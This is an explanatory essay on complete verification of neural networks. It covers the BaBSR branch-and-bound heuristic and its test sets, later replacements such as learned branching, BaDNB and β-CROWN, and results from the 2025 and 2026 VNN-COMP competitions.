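Loose limits mean larger triangles and more splits, but each split takes much less computation. BaBSRL is a compromise between BaBSR and reluBaB. It uses the same score as BaBSR, but after each choice an LP solver tightens the limits of only the layer just before the selected ReLU. The remaining layers get the faster update.

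### The new test sets

The paper adds two image networks and a set of artificial ones. The larger image network, Robust MNIST, classifies handwritten digits and follows a design by Wong and Kolter. Its two convolutional layers have 3,136 and 1,568 ReLUs, and a fully connected layer has another 100. The smaller image network is a reduced version with the same structure and 1,226 ReLUs. Each property is robustness to changes of at most ε per pixel.

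| Test set | Properties | ReLUs | ε | Time per LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MNIST | 1,000 | 4,804 | 0.14 to 0.175 | over 2 s |
| Reduced Robust MNIST | 1,200 | 1,226 | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.17 s |

The reduced network isolates the quality of the branching decisions because the one-hour limit allows about 21,000 LPs on it. The larger network allows fewer than 1,800, so even a very good choice of splits may not be enough to finish in time. Existing convolutional test sets used a single ε for each network, so harder properties usually meant bigger networks. Using seven values of ε on each network varies the difficulty while keeping the time per LP about the same.

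The networks may favour BaBSR, however. Wong and Kolter trained their digit classifier to do well on their own bound. It had a test error of 1.80%, and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel were guaranteed not to raise the error above 5.82%. They noted that the bound is far tighter on networks trained this way than on others. BaBSR uses that bound for its scores and its intermediate limits, so it would probably do less well on ordinary networks.

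TwinStream tests what happens when neurons in the same layer are strongly correlated. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network, which receive the same inputs. The last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive margin m. The output is therefore always m, so the property that it is positive is always true. The 81 problems combine three input sizes, three depths, three widths and margins of 1, 10 and 100.

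This is obvious from the network's construction, but hard to prove with a relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. For example, if y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + m, with x between −2 and 2, the relaxation allows the first ReLU to output 0 and the second to output 1 at x = 0, so its lower bound on y is m − 1. With m = 0.5, the relaxation cannot prove the property without a split. Deeper networks accumulate such errors over many pairs. Bunel and colleagues warn that TwinStream's weights are random, not trained, and may not resemble those of real networks.

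### Results on the image networks

Planet, Reluplex, reluBaB and Neurify solved none of the easy properties of the image networks within 100 seconds. Bunel and colleagues present BaBSR's choice of ReLUs as much more effective than those of Reluplex and Neurify. This test alone doesn't establish that, because the tools also differ in their bounds, LP solvers and programming languages. reluBaB failed mainly because recomputing every bound with an LP takes so long.

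The main remaining competitors were ERAN and the group's Gurobi baseline, MIPplanet. ERAN, from Gagandeep Singh and colleagues at ETH Zurich, combines fast approximate bounds with exact solvers. Bunel and colleagues compare the methods with cactus plots, which show the share of properties solved as the time limit grows. The plots show which method has solved more properties at a given time, but they are too coarse to give precise margins and don't show whether two methods solved the same properties.

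On the larger network, BaBSR beat both MIPplanet and ERAN. It beat MIPplanet on both true and false properties, with an especially large lead on the false ones. Bunel and colleagues take this as evidence that branch and bound is good at finding counterexamples in large networks. That is plausible, but BaBSR also tests a promising input at every node, and the overall result does not show how much of the benefit comes from those tests and how much from the search.

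The results were closer on the reduced network. BaBSR was much faster on easy properties, but MIPplanet did slightly better on the hardest ones, most of which were true. On PCAMNIST, the group's earlier set of small digit networks, BaBSR also did best on easy properties and fell behind MIPplanet on difficult ones. BaBSR's advantage over a general solver therefore depended on both network size and property difficulty.

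### Results on TwinStream

MIPplanet clearly performed best on TwinStream, and BaBSR performed worst among the group's ReLU-splitting methods. Bunel and colleagues had expected this because of how BaBSR scores neurons. Fixing one ReLU changes the limits on every neuron correlated with it, and if the correlation is perfect, it also fixes their states. The score is calculated as if everything else stayed the same, so it misses most of the effect.

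BaBSRL did better than both BaBSR and reluBaB. This supports the explanation, since BaBSRL's LP can detect some of the changes in correlated neurons without all of reluBaB's computation. The group suggested that BaBSRL might be the better choice for large networks with highly correlated layers, where MIPplanet would probably be too slow. This remained a conjecture because TwinStream contains only small networks.

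Every property in TwinStream is true by construction, but Reluplex and NSVerify, a verifier by Michael Akintunde and colleagues, wrongly reported counterexamples for several of them. Bunel and colleagues counted these properties as unsolved.

### The remaining bottlenecks

Bunel and colleagues identified the time spent solving linear programs (LPs) as a main obstacle to verifying larger networks. The larger image network has about four times as many ReLUs as the reduced one, but each of its LPs takes about twelve times as long. BaBSR solves at least one LP per node, so on a large enough network it would run out of time after a few splits, however well it chose them.

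Computing tight intermediate bounds is the second bottleneck. It is worthwhile on small networks, which is why Bunel and colleagues left BaBSR and BaBSRL out of the ACAS comparison, but on the image networks it takes more computation than it saves. They found no fixed rule for how many bounds to recompute and advise deciding case by case, based on the network's size, the number of inputs and the correlations between weights.

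The third is the score, which becomes less useful deep in the search. Once BaBSR has split the neurons with the largest estimated gains, the remaining scores are small and give little guidance on which neuron to split next. This may be why MIPplanet caught up on the hardest properties, which need the longest searches. Later assessments are mixed. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, credit methods of this kind with strong performance and adapt the idea to properties that compare a network's outputs on two inputs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes BaBSR's scores as quick to compute but only coarse approximations of the real gain from a split.

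## What later complete verifiers kept and replaced, 2020 to 2026

Later researchers worked separately on BaBSR's branching score and on the linear program (LP) that BaBSR solves at every node, because they could change a branch-and-bound verifier's branching rule without changing how it computes bounds.

### Learning which neuron to split

Lu and Kumar, two of the 2020 paper's six authors, were the first to try to replace its branching score. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019), they trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching, the slow method that tries every split and keeps the best. A graph neural network holds a list of numbers for each node of a graph and updates it from the node's neighbours. Here the graph is the network being verified. Each neuron starts with its limits l and u, its bias and its values in the LP solution. The updates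 run forward through the layers and then backward, so a neuron's final score can reflect how a split would affect other layers, which BaBSR's score ignores.

The training examples came from properties of 565 images. If a problem has lower bound L and a split gives bounds L₁ and L₂, the gain is:

m = (min(L₁, 0) + min(L₂, 0) − 2L) / (−2L)

A split that proves both halves has a gain of 1. If the bound is −3 before a split, and the split raises it to −2 in one half but leaves it at −3 in the other, the gain is 1/6. Measuring every split was too slow even for training, so Lu and Kumar measured the splits BaBSR ranked highest plus a random sample from every layer. When the trained network picks a split with too small a gain, a fast heuristic replaces it. A version called GNN-online also learns from these corrections during the run.

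The test used 1,666 robustness properties of a "Base" network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Only the branching rule differed between BaBSR and the learned methods. On the 773 properties of medium difficulty, the average time fell from 1,370 seconds with BaBSR to 592 with the learned rule and 556 with GNN-online. The learned rule also cut the time by more than 40% on two larger networks, "Wide" and "Deep", that it was not trained on.

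Lu and Kumar used BaBSR to set the size of the allowed image changes in these properties, and sorted the properties by how long BaBSR took on them. The hard group therefore contains properties on which BaBSR was slow, and even the Gurobi baseline MIPplanet beat it there. The easy group is more convincing evidence for the learned rule, because it contains only properties that BaBSR solved within 800 seconds. The learned rule still halved the average time on that group, from 545 to 273 seconds.

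### Testing a shortlist

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, by Alessandro De Palma, Bunel, Kohli and four others, introduced a simpler remedy that needs no training. Its verifier, BaDNB, uses a rule called filtered smart branching. The rule takes the few ReLUs that BaBSR scores highest, computes a fast bound on both halves of each split, and picks the ReLU whose split improves the bounds most. A shortlist of ten requires 20 bounds, however many ReLUs the network has. Computing the bounds catches errors like the one in the earlier two-ReLU example, where the score predicted a gain in both halves but one half gained nothing.

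The paper reports that this rule performs about as well as the learned one, and that BaDNB as a whole cut average verification times by factors of up to 50. Much of the speedup came from a new way to compute bounds. BaDNB gives each layer its own copy of the variables it shares with the next layer, and adds a penalty for any disagreement between the copies. Each layer then becomes a small problem that can be solved directly. Any set of penalties gives a valid lower bound, so the program can stop improving them at any time. A graphics processor (GPU) can handle several hundred such problems at once.

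Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested the branching rule more cleanly in *Beta-CROWN* by running the same verifier with both rules. On the Base network, shortlisting cut the average number of nodes from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the time from 226 to 118 seconds. On the Deep network, it cut the nodes from 205 to 41 but saved less than half a second, because the search was already short.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls filtered smart branching the standard rule in recent work, and proposes simulating several splits in a row to see their later effects.

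### Replacing the LP solver

LP solvers are hard to run efficiently on GPUs, so *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with bound propagation, the kind of backward pass that BaBSR had used only for scores and intermediate limits. Wong and Kolter had set the slope α of the line under each unfixed ReLU by formula. Xu and colleagues instead used gradient ascent to adjust all the slopes step by step, within the safe range from 0 to 1, to raise the bound.

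A small example, which is not from their paper, shows the effect:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + 0.5

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the property to prove is y > 0. The second ReLU is always passing and contributes x₁ + 1. The first has an input between −2 and 2, so Wong and Kolter's slope is 0.5. That gives y ≥ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.5, which can be as low as −0.5. A slope of 0 gives y ≥ x₁ + 1.5, which is at least 0.5, so the property is proved.

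With the intermediate limits fixed, the best slopes give exactly the LP's bound. Tuning the slopes can also give a tighter bound than the LP, because the slopes used in earlier layers affect the limits l and u of later neurons, which are fixed in the LP.

Splitting causes a new problem, however, because bound propagation ignores the constraints that splits add. Suppose the verifier had split the first ReLU instead of tuning its slope. In the passing half, y = 2x₁ + x₂ + 1.5, whose minimum over the box is −1.5, at (−1, −1). But x₁ + x₂ is −2 there, so the ReLU is blocked and the point does not belong to this half. An LP solver would exclude the point by enforcing x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Bound propagation still returns −1.5, and with no ReLU left to split, the search cannot improve that bound.

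Xu and colleagues proved that bound propagation alone is incomplete, and that checking the fully split parts with an LP solver restores completeness. Their verifier uses the LP solver only when 12,000 unsolved parts have accumulated. Otherwise it bounds hundreds of parts at once on a GPU. On Lu and Kumar's properties for the Deep network, the average time fell from 2,855 seconds with BaBSR to 82 seconds. The verifier kept BaBSR's branching score, so the gain came from the new bounds and the hardware.

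### How β enters the bound

β-CROWN removed the remaining need for LPs. Its first author, Shiqi Wang, had earlier worked on ReluVal and Neurify, and Kolter is a co-author. The method gives each split a multiplier β ≥ 0 and changes the function to be minimized:

- Passing (x̂ ≥ 0): subtract β·x̂
- Blocked (x̂ ≤ 0): add β·x̂

At any point that obeys the split, the extra term is zero or negative, so the minimum is still a safe lower bound. At a point that violates the split, the term is a penalty. In the example above, the passing half becomes:

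2x₁ + x₂ + 1.5 − β(x₁ + x₂)

With β = 0 the bound is −1.5, as before. With β = 0.5 it is −0.5. With β = 1 the x₂ terms cancel, leaving x₁ + 1.5, which is at least 0.5, so the half is proved. With β = 3 the bound is −1.5 again, which is loose but still valid.

In a deeper network, the backward pass adds each β term when it reaches the layer of the split neuron, then continues towards the inputs. Gradient ascent tunes the α and β values together. Wang and colleagues proved that the best values give the same bound as the LP when the intermediate limits are fixed. If no input satisfies all the splits, the bound can rise without limit, and the verifier can discard that part.

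They compared complete verifiers on 100 of the CIFAR-10 properties for each network, with a limit of one hour. The table gives the average time and the share of properties that timed out:

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| GNN-online | 1,795 s (33%) | 1,367 s (15%) | 1,055 s (4%) |
| Fast and Complete | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
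| BaDNB | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR's score | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, shortlist | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

The abstract of *Beta-CROWN* reports a speed-up of up to three orders of magnitude over LP-based methods. By these averages, the faster version ran at 20, 37 and about 480 times the speed of BaBSR, and at 6 to 19 times that of Fast and Complete. The advantage over BaBSR may be larger than this, because runs that timed out were counted as taking only one hour. But the figures for the other tools came from runs by those tools' own developers, and BaBSR ran without a GPU.

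Better bounds contributed more to the speedup than better branching. On the Base network, replacing BaBSR's bounds while keeping its branching score made verification about ten times faster, and shortlisting then doubled the speed. BaBSR spent about 2.3 seconds per node, while β-CROWN with the same score spent less than half a millisecond. In the 2018 paper, BaBSB had beaten Planet by spending far longer on each node. The GPU verifiers improved on this by cutting the time per node without returning to loose bounds.

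### The 2026 competition

β-CROWN became part of α,β-CROWN, which won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2021. It won again in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. By then it used branch and bound on both inputs and neurons, the two kinds of splitting that Bunel and colleagues had compared.

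The latest results are in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The organizers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The best tool on each of the 24 main-track benchmarks scored 100, and the others scored a proportion of that.

| Place | Tool | Score | Properties solved, of 3,373 | Wrong answers |
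|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |

α,β-CROWN's developers describe branch and bound as the most important part of their tool, and cite the 2018 paper for it. They have added cutting planes, extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation. They have also extended branching beyond ReLUs, an idea that Bunel and colleagues had suggested in 2018 but not tested. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, designed the branching rule for this. They point out that BaBSR's estimate stops at the layer before the split neuron. Theirs reuses linear bounds saved from the first pass to estimate the effect all the way back to the inputs.

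Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines known techniques, including tuned slopes and mixed integer programming, with its own GPU branch-and-bound solver, which they call "maybe new". It finished less than 3% behind a tool developed over years of research.

Like Planet, and unlike the Oxford group's methods, NeuralSAT learns from conflicts between neuron states. It came second in 2025. Its fourth place in 2026 was partly due to penalties. On one benchmark of sentence classifiers, it solved 963 of 1,080 properties but lost all its points because it gave 86 wrong answers.

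### What branching adds

One entrant, SuperSimple, never branches. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built it as a baseline. It searches for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, which follows the network's gradient towards a violation while staying inside the allowed region. If it finds none, it tries to prove the property with a single round of bound propagation, first with fixed slopes and then with tuned ones.

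| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN: proofs | α,β-CROWN: counterexamples | SuperSimple: proofs | SuperSimple: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 139 | 47 | 54 | 38 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 418 | 662 | 161 | 662 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 121 | 29 | 120 | 29 |
| Whole main track | 1,982 | 1,182 | 544 | 1,007 |

On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN solved all 186 properties and SuperSimple solved 92. Across the main track, SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so branching seems to matter much more for proving true properties than for refuting false ones. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of branching, since α,β-CROWN also had a GPU, cutting planes and a mixed integer solver, while SuperSimple ran on CPUs. On MalBeWare, one round of bounds was enough to solve nearly every property.

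The image benchmarks CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet would exaggerate the gap further, because their designers had already removed the properties that plain bound propagation could prove. SuperSimple proved nothing on either benchmark.

The ACAS Xu results also show the field's progress. The time limit was 116 seconds per property, even for the one that had taken Reluplex days of computation.

These networks are small, with about 13,000 parameters each. The largest in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to vary, so size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties. It settled only 38 of 60 properties on a set of image classifiers that Kaulen had chosen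 partly because earlier runs of α,β-CROWN had timed out on them.

### Doubtful counterexamples and unchecked proofs

Rounding errors, which spoiled some of Gurobi's counterexamples in the 2018 tests, still cause disputes. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a property can be true on the stated region but false on a slightly larger one. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct.

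Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly within the stated region. The organizers run the network on it in a fixed software environment, with three possible outcomes:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that claimed a proof is wrong.
- If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the result cannot be used against a claimed proof.
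- Otherwise, the answer is incorrect.

This makes the verdict reproducible, but the reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so a borderline case could come out differently on another system.

Proofs get no comparable check, so the organizers can expose a false one only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. Those proofs may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The vision transformer benchmark's designers had also removed the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

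Another set, SoundnessBench, contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on this set, and NeuralSAT gave eight of its wrong answers there. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal is to have proofs that a separate program can check.

### Tracing the influence

Later verifiers most clearly kept BaBSR's branching score. Xu and colleagues used it directly, and the filtered smart branching heuristic starts from it. The 2020 competition and the papers on Fast and Complete and β-CROWN all tested verifiers on CIFAR-10 properties that Lu and Kumar had selected with BaBSR. Later verifiers also kept the branch-and-bound framework, as α,β-CROWN's citation of the 2018 paper shows.

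The fast bounds originated separately, in incomplete verification, with Wong and Kolter's method and CROWN, the 2018 method α,β-CROWN is named after. Two groups moved to GPUs in parallel. Bunel and colleagues published an early version of BaDNB's bounds in 2020, and Xu and colleagues describe that work as concurrent with their own. NeuralSAT took its conflict learning from SAT solvers. Vibecheck's branch and bound fits the framework, but that alone does not show that its design came from the Oxford papers.

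The group's own test sets have fared less well than its methods. The 30 benchmarks of the 2026 competition do not include PCAMNIST, TwinStream or the robust MNIST sets. ACAS Xu remains, but it came from Katz and colleagues. A later image set, Oval21, is still used indirectly. The Relusplitter benchmark takes some Oval21 problems and rewrites the networks so that more ReLUs are unfixed, which makes the same properties harder to prove.
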